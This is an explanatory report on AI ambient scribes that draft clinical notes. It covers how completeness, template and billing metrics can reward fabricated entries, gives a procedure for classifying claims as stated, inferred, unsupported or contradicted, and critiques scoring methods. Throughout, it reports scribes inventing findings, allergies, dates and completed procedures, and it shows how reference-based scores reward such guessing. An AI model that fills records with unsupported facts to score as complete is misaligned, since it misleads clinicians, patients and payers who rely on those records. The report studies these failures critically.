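# Completeness Metrics and Fabricated Content in AI Clinical Documentation

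## How AI drafts clinical notes and what the notes are used for

An ambient scribe is software that records a clinical visit and drafts a note from the conversation. The clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft, which then becomes the medical record of that visit. Scribes are meant to save clinicians time. *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, reports that US clinicians work an average of 57 hours a week, including 7 hours of administrative work. In one study it cites, scribes cut documentation time by a fifth, or about two minutes per appointment.

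Developers and buyers often judge the drafts by how complete they are, how fully they fill a template, or how much billing they can support. Each of those scores can rise because the software caught something real that a tired doctor would have left out. Each can also rise because the draft contains a fabricated entry: a statement presented as fact that neither the visit nor the record available to the system supports. (The term implies no intent.)

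Ambient scribes are already common in American hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed a national survey of 2,203 hospitals from April to October 2025. Ambient documentation was the most common of the 16 AI uses in the survey, at 73% of hospitals, and 45% used AI to generate or suggest billing codes from the chart. A hospital can answer yes even if only a few of its doctors record their visits, so the 73% figure doesn't measure the share of notes that start as AI drafts. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) put adoption at 62.6% in June 2025 among hospitals using Epic, the largest US vendor of electronic records. The same caution applies to this figure, which includes every hospital in a health system that was still installing the software.

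Surveys of individual doctors give lower numbers. The American Medical Association (AMA) asked 1,342 doctors which AI uses they had brought into their practice for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). It found that use for documentation or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026, a finding GAO repeats. The answer option covered billing codes, medical charts and visit notes, so a doctor who uses AI only to suggest codes would count. A separate option covering discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes drew 30%. In Britain, *Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) found that 14% of 1,003 general practitioners used a scribe in August 2025 and another 39% meant to start soon. The respondents were volunteers from an online doctors' network and were probably keener on technology than most.

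### From recording to signed note

In an invented visit, a 61-year-old man who takes amlodipine for high blood pressure comes in with a cough that has lasted ten days. A nurse measures his blood pressure and enters it in the record before the doctor arrives. The doctor asks about fever and breathlessness, and he has neither. She listens to his chest without commenting, tells him it is probably a virus, renews the amlodipine and asks him to come back if he is still coughing in two weeks.

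Most vendors keep their designs private, but *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (Morse, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of a scribe its authors built for their employer, the US telehealth company Included Health. The scribe's models date from 2024 or earlier and are well behind today's, but the order of the steps is still a useful guide.

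The first step is to transcribe the audio, for which Included Health used OpenAI's speech recognition model, Whisper. On 32 recordings of mock visits, its word error rate was 0.26, or roughly one wrong, missing or added word for every four words in the human transcript. Giving Whisper a list of 200 key terms lowered the rate to 0.21. Many of these errors are harmless, but some can reverse a finding. The physician Rebecca Andrews points out in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows* that "do" and "don't" sound much alike. If the man with the cough says "I don't get breathless" and "don't" is transcribed as "do", the transcript records a symptom he denied.

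A language model then writes the draft note. In the Included Health system, GPT-4o received the transcript with worked examples and wrote three sections in parallel: the history of the present illness, a summary of earlier visits and measurements, and the assessment and plan. Each section then went back to GPT-4o with a second prompt to verify it. The software combined the sections under the standard headings, and half of all drafts arrived within 14.4 seconds. The verification step may well catch errors, but it is not an independent audit because the same model writes and checks the note.

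To draft a note from a transcript, the model has to select, compress and rephrase, and it can infer things that nobody said. One of Andrews's patients said she guessed she could try to eat more meat for protein, and the scribe recorded her as a vegetarian, which she is not.

The clinician then edits the draft. Morse and colleagues compared drafts with the notes clinicians submitted and found that drafts of the present-illness section were only 4% longer on average, with very similar wording. They concluded that clinicians mainly trim the drafts. They treated the submitted note as correct because the company requires clinicians to review every draft thoroughly, so a fabricated sentence that a clinician left in would count as correct.

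The clinician who signs the note takes responsibility for it. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of 14 emergency department sites, reports faster notes and a lighter documentation burden, but also lists reviewing, editing and legally signing machine-assisted drafts as a new duty. A medical coder then reads the signed note and assigns standard codes for the diagnoses and services, which go on the bill to the insurer. GAO describes software that suggests codes to human coders as already widespread, and newer tools can assign the codes on their own. When they do, one AI system may be reading what another wrote, with a single human review in between.

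### The parts of a note, and what a microphone can support

Clinicians commonly organise a note under four headings known as SOAP: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (what the clinician finds), assessment and plan. Billing manuals divide the note a little differently. The *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2022) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, separates the history into the chief complaint, the history of the present illness, the review of systems, and past, family and social history. The parts vary widely in how much of their content anyone says aloud.

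| Part | What it holds | Where the support comes from |
|---|---|---|
| History | The complaint, how it developed, past illnesses, family and social circumstances | Mostly speech, plus questionnaires and older records |
| Review of systems | Symptoms by body system, present or absent | Speech or a questionnaire, and only for symptoms that somebody asked about or mentioned |
| Examination | Vital signs and what the clinician saw, felt or heard | Instruments and the clinician's senses; speech only if the clinician states the finding |
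| Assessment | Diagnoses and the reasoning behind them | The clinician's judgement, which the patient may hear only in part |
| Plan | Drugs, tests, referrals, advice, follow-up | Speech, plus orders typed into the record |

In the cough visit, the doctor listened to the patient's lungs but didn't say what she heard, so the transcript contains no finding. If the draft note still says "lungs clear", the model has filled in the usual finding for a patient like this one. The entry may be correct, but the model would have written the same words if she had heard a crackle or skipped the examination. Included Health avoided this problem by not using AI to draft the objective section.

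The review of systems carries a similar risk. Doctors value "pertinent negatives", symptoms whose absence helps rule something out. "No chest pain, no leg swelling" looks as professional in the note as "No fever, no shortness of breath", but only the second is supported by this visit, because nobody asked about chest pain or leg swelling.

A tester who has only the audio would wrongly flag some legitimate entries as inventions. For example, a blood pressure reading may be in the patient's record but not on the recording, and a draft can include it if the software had access to it. Medicare also lets patients supply history through a portal or questionnaire that the clinician then reviews, according to CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026).

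### Who reads the note

The next clinician reads the note to decide what to do. If a patient comes back in two weeks still coughing, a different doctor will want to know whether the patient's lungs were clear the first time, because a change would be significant. Extra text makes the note less useful to this reader even when it is accurate. One British GP told Blease and colleagues that the scribe "makes every consult look the same", which made rereading the notes less meaningful.

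The payer reads the note, or may ask to, to check that the visit was necessary and that the bill matches the service. An old edition of the CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* states, "If it is not documented, it has not been done." Generations of clinicians have taken this as a reason to write more down. It also encourages readers to assume the converse, that whatever is in the note did happen, which makes fabricated entries easier to believe.

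Auditors and courts may also read the note years later, when no one remembers the visit. Shryock (2026) reports in *Your AI scribe is saving you time* that lawyers and auditors have begun to read AI-drafted notes closely. Brady (2026) reports in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* that hard-to-detect errors could lead to lawsuits. For these readers, a false "lungs clear" might be worse than a blank, because a blank leaves open whether the doctor examined the chest, while the false entry is a signed statement that she did and found nothing abnormal.

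### How a note turns into payment in the United States

The bill for an office visit has one or more diagnosis codes and a service code that indicates the level of service. For established patients, the office visit codes run from 99211 to 99215, and higher levels pay more.

Until 2021, a visit's billing level depended partly on how many items the provider documented. *Evaluation and Management (E/M)*, from the Medicare billing contractor Noridian, explains that under guidelines from 1995 and 1997, reviewers counted the documented elements of history, body systems and examination findings toward the level. CMS and the AMA, which maintains the service codes, dropped this counting for office visits in 2021 and for most other visit types, including hospital, nursing home and home visits, in 2023. The level now depends on medical decision-making or the clinician's total time that day, except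 in emergency departments, where time doesn't count. The history and examination must still be medically appropriate, but their extent doesn't affect the level, and CMS tells clinicians not to choose a level by the volume of documentation.

Decision-making has three elements: the number and seriousness of the problems the clinician addressed, the data she reviewed, and the risk involved in managing the patient. Since the change, padding the examination no longer raises the billing level of an office visit, but an extra problem in the assessment, even an invented one, can help raise it. In the cough visit, "hypertension, continue amlodipine" is a legitimate second problem because the doctor renewed the drug. If the drug had only appeared on the patient's medication list, the same line would credit her with a decision she never made.

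ICD-10-CM diagnosis codes matter more in two other payment systems. The first is Medicare's payment for hospital stays, which is generally a fixed sum that depends on the patient's diagnosis-related group. Many groups have higher-paying versions for patients with complications or other serious conditions, so a single secondary diagnosis can raise the payment for the whole stay. The second is risk adjustment, which gives private insurers in the Medicare Advantage program a higher payment for each member whose diagnoses predict higher costs. Naming a chronic disease in an office note may raise the insurer's payment for that patient the following year, even if it doesn't change the price of the visit.

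### Three stand-ins for a good note

A good note is true, contains what its readers will need, and makes that information easy to find. Measuring this takes a lot of work because someone competent has to compare the note with the visit, so people use a proxy that is easier to measure.

Completeness is the share of the claims belonging in a note that actually appear there. A claim is one separately checkable statement, such as a dose or a finding. Completeness captures omissions, which are a real danger, but it ignores everything else in the note, so an invented sentence doesn't lower the score. It can also conflict with brevity. When Morse and colleagues trained a small model on about 130,000 pairs of drafts and clinician-edited notes, the model shortened the present-illness section by 17% and removed repetition, but it also deleted some pertinent negatives. A completeness score would reflect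 only the missing negatives. The team hadn't yet tested whether clinicians preferred the shorter version.

Template coverage is the share of a note format's expected headings or fields that are filled in. It is the easiest of the three metrics to compute and probably the furthest from what people want to measure. If the doctor never examined a patient's abdomen, the abdomen field should be empty, but the score counts an empty field as a gap.

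Coding yield is the billable codes, or the payment, that a note can support. Buyers look at this measure. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* describes a pilot in a nonacademic health system that tracked relative value units, which Medicare uses to price clinicians' work. Coding yield rises when a note documents a sick patient's care thoroughly, but it also rises when a note includes a diagnosis the patient doesn't have. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that insurers and billing companies are already arguing over whether AI billing tools add to costs.

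Medicine has had a similar problem before. In *E/M revisions to code descriptors & guidelines 2021-2023*, the AMA blames the old counting rules for "note bloat" because their check-box requirements encouraged clinicians to copy, paste and tick boxes once practices had electronic records. The item count was supposed to reflect the work of the visit, but clinicians began adding items to meet it. The AMA lobbies for physicians and wanted the rules gone, and its account concerns excess text, with no count of how many ticked boxes were false. The account makes the worry about AI scribes reasonable but doesn't show whether it is correct.

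The cleanest way to test whether a completeness target adds unsupported entries is to keep the visits and the software fixed, change only the target, and count the fabricated entries under each. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software may care more about how the AI's notes compare with those its clinicians would have written themselves, which also contain errors. The two comparisons can give different answers, because a completeness target could make an AI scribe worse than it would otherwise be but still better than a doctor typing from memory late in the evening.

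Reporting fabricated claims only as a percentage can hide an increase in their number. Suppose a visit produces 40 facts that belong in the note. One draft makes 20 claims, of which 19 are correct and among those facts. A second draft, written under pressure to be complete, makes 40 claims, of which 38 are correct and among those facts. Completeness doubles from 47.5% to 95%, while grounding, the share of a note's claims that a stated source supports, stays at 95%. But the number of fabricated claims also doubles, from one to two. Whether the added completeness is worth the extra fabricated claim depends on what the claims are.

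Either comparison requires evidence of what happened in the visit, and that evidence often isn't kept. GAO warns that some tools may not store recordings and transcripts, which limits independent checks of accuracy, and Included Health doesn't retain its transcripts. Anyone who plans to test a scribe has to arrange, before the first visit, to keep the recordings and transcripts with the patients' consent.

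## Deciding what counts as a fabricated entry

A tester who has the recording and the transcript still needs a rule for what counts as support for an entry. Two careful reviewers who agree on everything that happened in the cough visit can still disagree about "lungs clear", because one checks whether the software had evidence for it and the other judges whether it is probably true.

An entry counts as fabricated if the transcript doesn't support it, so "lungs clear" in the draft is fabricated even if the patient's lungs were clear. Bahamonde (2026), in *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, similarly distinguishes between observed, inferred and verified statements, and warns that unverified does not mean false. Testing for support is also more practical than testing for truth, because a reviewer can search the transcript for a mention of the patient's lungs but can't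 go back and listen to his chest.

### A procedure for one sentence

1. Split the sentence into claims. "BP 138/84, lungs clear, no leg swelling" makes three, and they may get different verdicts.
2. List the sources that count: the audio, the transcript, the parts of the chart the software could read and, for a signed note, the clinician's own observation. Settle the list before anyone reads a note.
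3. Find every passage in those sources that bears on the claim. Read to the end of the visit, because people correct themselves.
4. Give the claim one of the four verdicts below.
5. If the claim is unsupported or contradicted, record the kind of error and, separately, how much harm it could do.

| Verdict | Test | Example from the cough visit |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | A source contains the claim, in the same or equivalent words | "No fever" |
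| Reasonably inferred | No source contains it, but a competent clinician would conclude it from what the sources do contain | "Probable viral respiratory infection", from a cough and the words "probably a virus" |
| Unsupported | No source contains it or leads to it | "No leg swelling" |
| Contradicted | A source gives a different answer | "Return in one week if still coughing", when the doctor said two |

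Unsupported and contradicted claims are both fabricated entries.

The number of fabricated entries depends on whether sentences are split into individual facts. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, who all worked for the scribe company Tortus AI, had pairs of doctors check whether the transcript supported each sentence of notes written by GPT-4. When the unit is a sentence, one with an invented dose and four correct facts counts the same as one that is entirely invented.

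When the audio and the transcript disagree, the audio takes precedence. If speech recognition mishears a patient's "don't" as "do" and the draft repeats the error, the right verdict is "contradicted", even though the draft matches the transcript. A comment should attribute the error to speech recognition, since a better note-writing model would probably have repeated it.

A clinician's unspoken observations are difficult to handle as a source. When she reviews a draft that says "lungs clear", she can confirm the entry from her own observation, which gives the signed note support that the draft lacked. A test of drafts should therefore not count her unspoken observations as support, though a test of signed notes can.

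Most of the argument is about inferred entries. One way to narrow it is to accept only what the source entails, meaning what must be true if the source is true. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written discharge instructions, defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor entails. "Takes a blood pressure drug" passes this test if the source says "takes amlodipine for high blood pressure." "Probable viral respiratory infection" doesn't quite pass, though most doctors would accept it. In TechTarget's report, a patient who said she could eat more meat was recorded as a vegetarian. That entry is neither entailed nor an inference most doctors would accept, because people who already eat meat say the same thing.

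### Fabrication and its neighbours

Drafts also contain errors that involve little or no invention, and a tester who counts all errors together can't tell a vendor what to fix. Most of the examples below come from *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a census of the errors three commercial scribes made on 142 mock consultations.

| Error | In the visit | In the note | Fabricated entry? |
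|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient answers a question about allergies | A new prescription and nothing about allergies | No |
| Misplaced text | The patient took his own temperature at home | The temperature appears among the vital signs | Only if the heading changes the claim, as here |
| Misattribution | The patient's maternal grandmother had breast cancer | The patient's mother had it | Yes |
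| Plan recorded as done | Reception still has to arrange an ECG | ECG performed in clinic today | Yes |
| Possibility recorded as a diagnosis | The clinician says the symptoms suggest gastroenteritis | "Gastroenteritis", with no qualifier | Yes, as to the certainty |

The note in the last row is hypothetical. In the real case the scribe left the diagnosis out altogether, which is an omission.

The last three errors meet the definition because the claim as written has no support. They are worth reporting separately, though, because each is based on something from the visit. A model that turns "we'll book an ECG" into "ECG performed" has failed to distinguish a planned test from a completed one, and telling it not to invent facts may not prevent that.

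The heading above an entry is part of its meaning, so accurate text can become false when it is put in the wrong section. A reader who sees a home temperature under vital signs will assume the clinic measured it. Similarly, if a draft puts a patient's telephone description of a rash under examination findings, the draft records an examination that never took place.

Published schemes classify errors differently. Hose, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Preliminary Patient Safety Classification System for Generative AI*, sorted errors by whether they arise at the input or output stage, and tried the scheme on a patient chatbot and an ambient scribe. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, applied that scheme's four output classes to two commercial scribes. An omission leaves out key information, an addition puts in something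 inappropriate or irrelevant, a wrong output is incorrect, and irrelevant or misplaced text is technically correct but doesn't suit the clinical context.

None of these four classes matches the fabricated entry. Fox and colleagues used the same classes and put invented patient names under "addition" but invented dates under "wrong output". Their largest group of findings is labeled "omissions", but 20 of the 111 findings in it came from the search for fabricated content. Anyone who uses an audit's "addition" count as its count of fabricated entries will probably undercount them.

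Asgari and colleagues divide hallucinations into four classes. Fabrication is content with no evidence in the text, and negation denies a clinically relevant fact. Contextual errors mix unrelated topics, while causality errors give a cause that the text doesn't explicitly support. Of the 191 sentences their reviewers marked as hallucinated, 82 were fabrications, 56 negations, 33 contextual errors and 20 causality errors. A vendor that reported only "fabrications" on this scheme would leave out more than half of the hallucinated sentences. A sentence can contain a causality error even when both facts it links are true, because the causal link also needs support in the text.

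Asgari and colleagues grade harm separately, a practice worth copying. They call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise.

### Three hard cases

In one mock consultation for chest pain, the clinician asks about allergies, but the recording doesn't catch the answer. One scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That claim is unsupported, and the scribe should have noted that the answer was inaudible. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a false allergy entry could keep the patient from getting it.

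A chart could change that verdict. If the chart lists an aspirin allergy and the scribe can read it, the allergy is stated, although "patient reports aspirin allergy" would still be unsupported because the recording has no such report. If the chart says the patient has no known allergies, it contradicts the entry. If the chart lists the allergy but the scribe couldn't open the chart, the entry is correct but still fabricated, because the scribe guessed.

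Bad audio can also make it unclear whether an entry is fabricated. In another census finding, a note said why and when a patient stopped a drug, based on a stretch of transcript marked as uncertain. Two AI reviewers called this a fabrication, but a physician author who checked a sample of findings blind thought the transcript was too uncertain to call it one. Reviewers need a "can't tell" option for passages like this, and should replay the audio before choosing it.

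The second case involves a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still. The clinician proposes one and then says, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The draft reads "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues couldn't place this error in any class drawn from the published schemes, because the clinician had mentioned the device, so it wasn't pure invention, and they didn't regard it as a negation error. All 11 findings of this kind come from one consultation and amount to about two distinct errors, so they show that this kind of error can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

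Under the procedure, the claim is contradicted because the clinician's last statement about the device is the one that counts. Reviewers read to the end of the transcript because someone who searches for "thumb spica" will find it and may stop there. "Applied" is a separate mistake, since the clinician was describing what they were about to do. An order for a wrist brace in the chart would confirm the contradiction. A later order for a thumb spica would show that the clinician had changed the plan again, but not that anyone put the splint on.

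In the third case, a patient says the pain "started yesterday", and the draft has it "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". Fox and colleagues gave the scribes no visit date beyond what each product's application supplied, and the scribes produced the dates in the notes by counting back from the day of the test. For the mock visit, the date is unsupported. In a real clinic, the scribe would know the visit date, and if the visit was on August 10, "yesterday" would mean August 9. "Mid-morning" would still need separate support in the transcript.

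Vaguer time expressions are riskier to convert into dates. Another draft turned "last December" into December 2025, which conflicts with the age the patient gave. Even when the visit date is correct, "about three weeks ago" shouldn't become a calendar date, because an exact date hides the patient's uncertainty.

The lack of a patient chart could explain only some of the failures in the census. When Fox and colleagues excluded invented identities and invented dates, the two classes of failure that a chart might have prevented, the share of notes with at least one verified failure fell from 31.3% to 24.8%.

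### What happens when inference counts as support

In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) judged the same notes under two rules to test how much the definition matters. They work in the research group of Augnito, a clinical documentation vendor, which has an interest in definitions that produce lower error rates.

In one study, researchers had a language model write a SOAP note from each of 100 anonymised transcripts from several specialties, including cardiology, dermatology and family medicine. A language model then judged the notes twice, using a different prompt each time. The researchers don't name the model used for either step. The first prompt told the judge to mark as hallucinated any claim that the conversation didn't directly state. The second allowed paraphrases, equivalent medical terms and any "medically reasonable inference" that a trained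 clinician would draw. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2% with the first prompt and 9.1% with the second. Human annotators found a rate of 10.4%.

The notes were identical, so the whole drop comes from the judging. Allowing inference doesn't account for all of the drop, because the second judge also received entries from medical vocabularies and drug lists, and could look for support in all four sections of the note's fact list. Some of the claims that only the second judge accepted were plain translations, such as "nausea without emesis" for nausea with no vomiting, or lisinopril for Zestril, its brand name. The paper doesn't report how much of the drop came from translations and how much from inferences.

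The close match with the human annotators is also weaker evidence than it looks. The paper compares the rates at which reviewers flagged claims but doesn't report how often they agreed on individual claims. Two reviewers could each flag a tenth of the claims and choose different ones.

The paper's worked example shows what the looser rule allows. A man with burning stomach pain has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach lining and orders tests, but never names a diagnosis. The AI note's assessment begins "Peptic ulcer disease" (PUD), without "probable" or "suspected". Vachhani and colleagues count this as a valid inference. It is reasonable as a suspicion, but the example of an acceptable inference in their own scheme is the more cautious "Likely PUD". They also accept that the ulcer was "NSAID induced" (caused by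 drugs like ibuprofen), which would probably be a causality error under Asgari and colleagues' scheme because the doctor never said so.

Other entries in the example are harder to defend. The judge accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard summary for a patient with normal vital signs, but the printed transcript contains no vital signs. The note also gives a "15 pack-year" smoking history. Pack-years are packs per day multiplied by years, and the patient said only that he had smoked for about fifteen years. The paper's table of worked claims omits this entry. The table does show the judge catching two fabrications, a family history of colorectal cancer and a sulfonamide allergy, but neither appears in the printed note.

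"Strict" can mean opposite things in this literature. Vachhani and colleagues' strict judge holds the note to a higher standard and flags more suspected errors. Fox and colleagues' strict instruction leads to fewer flags, because it tells the reviewer to dismiss a suspected error that could be paraphrase, a documentation convention or "justified clinical inference". Clinicians may apply a less forgiving standard. In one exchange, two scribes recorded a confirmed list of current medication based on a clinician's speculation and a patient's ambiguous "yes". The AI reviewers accepted both entries, but a clinician with no other involvement in the study judged them to be genuine failures.

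### Where to allow inference

The main argument for judging entries only against the transcript is that the test is meant to catch plausible inventions, and a judge assessing whether entries are reasonable will tend to pass them. The rule is also easier to apply consistently, because reviewers need to find a supporting passage rather than agree on what a good doctor would conclude.

The argument for allowing inference is that a literal rule produces so many false alarms that reviewers may miss the real errors. Vachhani and colleagues also expect that developers who train or prompt models to satisfy such a rule will get notes that are faithful to the transcript but leave out the medical reasoning, an omission that could be dangerous. Doctors often treat a condition without naming it aloud, and a plan with no diagnosis is hard for the next clinician to follow.

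Separating translation from inference resolves much of this conflict. Every section of a note can safely replace a patient's words with medical terms and brand names with generic names. Inference that adds information belongs mainly in the assessment, where readers expect a judgement. Even there, the draft should keep the clinician's degree of certainty and mark any diagnosis that nobody said aloud, so the clinician can confirm or delete it.

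The history and review of systems should follow the stricter rule, with the readable chart and any questionnaires accepted as sources alongside the transcript. Every symptom recorded as absent needs a supporting question, answer or remark. The examination needs the strictest rule, under which only a spoken finding, an instrument reading or an entry by the clinician counts as support. Stock phrases such as "no acute distress" count as findings because later readers will take them that way.

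The plan should contain only what the clinician said or ordered. Vachhani and colleagues defend a plan entry that orders an HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, for a patient with classic symptoms, on the grounds that guidelines call for it. Yet their safety rules require the judge to flag any test that wasn't mentioned during the visit. If the plan lists a test that nobody ordered, the next doctor will look for a result that doesn't exist. Asgari and colleagues found fabrications mainly in the plan, which is another reason to allow no guesses there.

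Testers who can't agree on a rule can keep "reasonably inferred" as a separate verdict and report the error rate with and without those entries counted as fabricated. A buyer can then see how much of a low error rate depends on accepting the model's inferences.

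## Measuring completeness without rewarding invention

After reviewers have judged every claim, two fractions summarise the result. Both compare the note with a source, which can be the transcript, the chart or a reference note. A reference note is one the tester treats as the correct answer, usually because a clinician wrote it.

Completeness (claim recall) = claims on the source's list that the note contains ÷ all claims on that list

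Grounding (claim precision) = claims in the note that the source supports ÷ all claims in the note

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

F1 combines precision and recall into one score from 0 to 1 that stays close to the lower of the two. A note with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 gets an F1 of 0.18, although the plain average is 0.55. F1 therefore penalises a note that is accurate only because it records almost nothing. It is much less effective at penalising a note that gains recall by guessing, because a guess lowers the score only if it conflicts with the source.

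### What DocLens, ROUGE and MedCon compare

*DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) computes the two fractions automatically. GPT-4 splits the reference note into claims that each state one fact, and a language model checks whether the generated note entails each claim. The test then splits the generated note into claims and checks them against the reference.

Xie and colleagues aptly call the precision score "conciseness", because it falls whenever a note contains something the clinician left out, whether the patient said it or the model invented it. They check for invention with a separate measure, attribution. The system must cite the transcript lines behind each sentence, and the sentence passes only if those lines together entail it. A tester who reports only DocLens recall and precision therefore omits the method's check for fabrication. Another remedy is to keep recall and precision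 but take the claims from the conversation, as Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) did in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* when they used F1 as a training reward.

DocLens recall correlated with medical experts' completeness scores at 0.79 on examination sections and 0.73 on assessment and plan sections. ROUGE, an older measure of shared wording, correlated at 0.33 and −0.39. But the experts had the reference note and its list of claims in front of them when they scored completeness, and they saw only pairs of notes that the two measures ranked differently. The results show that DocLens is good at measuring agreement with a reference, but they don't test whether the reference was right.

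The choice of judge also affects the score. One reference recorded that an abdominal examination found no masses or tenderness. A generated note said only "No tenderness", but the open model Mistral gave it full credit on the grounds that a lack of tenderness could indicate a lack of masses. GPT-4 and the human experts did not give it full credit. Both models date from 2023, but any lenient judge could easily fill in a missing finding this way, so testers should check a sample of verdicts by hand.

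ROUGE counts the words and word pairs that two texts share and measures their longest shared word sequence. MedCon extracts medical concepts from the two notes being compared, using the Unified Medical Language System, a standard vocabulary, and calculates F1 on the two sets. *ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) used both metrics to score notes for a public collection of 207 role-played visits. MedCon ignores whether a concept is recorded as present or absent, so "chest pain" and "no chest pain" count as a match.

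Two of the paper's baselines show that a high score doesn't guarantee a good note. For each new visit, one baseline returned the note of the most similar patient in the training set. That note described somebody else, yet it scored 40.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE based on shared word sequences, while GPT-4 scored 46.0. The gap was wider on MedCon, at 33.3 against 57.8. But using the whole transcript as the note scored 55.7 on MedCon, almost level with GPT-4, because a transcript mentions nearly every concept that came up.

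In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) inserted an invented normal examination finding, such as intact cranial nerves, into each of 40 ACI-Bench reference notes and scored the altered note against the original. ROUGE fell by 0.016 from a perfect 1. A simplified version of MedCon didn't change, though it fell by 0.037 when they deleted a detail such as a dose. The researchers work for Suki AI, a scribe vendor that is developing its own AI judges as an alternative to these measures.

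More elaborate text-similarity measures may not help. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, 2022) compared 18 automatic measures with the judgements of five British general practitioners. A simple count of character edits matched the doctors' judgements as well as BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings.

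### Asking clinicians to rate the note

Clinicians can use the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) to rate a note without comparing it to a reference note. They score the note from 1 to 5 on each of nine attributes: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised and internally consistent, for a total between 9 and 45.

Accuracy and thoroughness have equal weight, so an extra point for thoroughness cancels a point lost for accuracy. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* used eight of the items to score 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6, and more than half of that lead came from thoroughness and organisation. The AI notes scored slightly lower on accuracy, at 4.67 against 4.83. Eighteen pairs are too few to conclude much from the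 accuracy gap, but the result shows that a higher total can hide a lower accuracy score.

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, added a yes-or-no question about hallucinations. Average ratings were nearly equal, at 4.20 for the AI notes and 4.25 for the physicians' notes. But reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference that the average ratings alone would not have shown.

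Raters may also disagree so much that the total score means very little. At a private emergency department in Melbourne, an emergency physician and another experienced clinician each scored 217 notes, about half of which a human scribe had helped to write. Their totals were almost uncorrelated (0.07), and one note got 18 from one rater and 41 from the other. All nine raters in the study then scored the same four notes, chosen as examples of good and poor quality, and their scores did not distinguish the good notes from the poor ones.

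The raters had no training in the scale, spent two to four minutes on each note and had no recording of the visit. One of them gave every note a 4 for accuracy because it was impossible to judge without having been there. That was reasonable, and anyone who rates a scribe's notes without the audio has the same problem.

Other studies report better agreement. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes the PDQI-9 as reliable, though for clinician-written notes, which it was designed to assess. Palm and colleagues' reviewers evaluated notes in their own specialties using the audio and transcript, and mostly agreed closely.

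When almost every note gets top marks, two raters can agree closely without distinguishing better notes from worse ones. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2026) replaced the rating criterion "up-to-date" with "free from hallucination". Two reviewers scored each note from the real clinics and were asked to reconcile any gap of two points or more. The study then measured their agreement by the average gap between their scores. A small gap would prove little here, because the average hallucination rating was 4.87 out of 5.

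### Reference notes contain facts that nobody said

Suppose the doctor in the cough visit heard nothing abnormal and wrote "lungs clear" in her own note, which a tester then uses as the reference. A scribe with only the audio guesses the same words.

| Measure | Effect of the guess on the score |
|---|---|
| ROUGE | Rises, because the words match |
| MedCon | Rises, if the draft hadn't already mentioned the lungs |
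| DocLens recall | Rises, because the draft now contains one more reference claim |
| DocLens precision | Rises or stays at 1, because the reference supports the claim |
| DocLens attribution | Falls, because no transcript line supports the claim |
| PDQI-9 | Thoroughness may rise; accuracy falls only if the rater checks the recording |

The central fault in scoring an AI scribe's draft against a clinician's note is that the score rewards guessing. The note draws on an examination and often a chart that the scribe had no access to, so a draft that leaves a finding from those sources blank scores lower than one that guesses it.

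*Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit at Amazon that indicates how large this gap is in ordinary practice. The researchers had a language model draft notes from the transcripts of 3,000 primary care visits at US hospitals, then compared the drafts with the clinicians' notes in the electronic record. For every fact missing from a draft, another model call used the transcript to assign a cause.

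| Why the fact was missing | Share of missing facts | Could a scribe with only the transcript have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| It was only in the chart, such as a dose or past history | 32.9% | No |
| It was an examination finding or vital sign that nobody spoke aloud | 32.0% | No |
| It was in the transcript, but the model left it out | 14.9% | Yes |
| The speakers only implied it, as with an assumed negative | 11.2% | Only by inference |
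| The clinician used lay wording, such as "labs" for a specific test | 2.6% | Only in part |
| Speech recognition garbled it | 0.8% | Not reliably |
| Other | 5.6% | Unclear |

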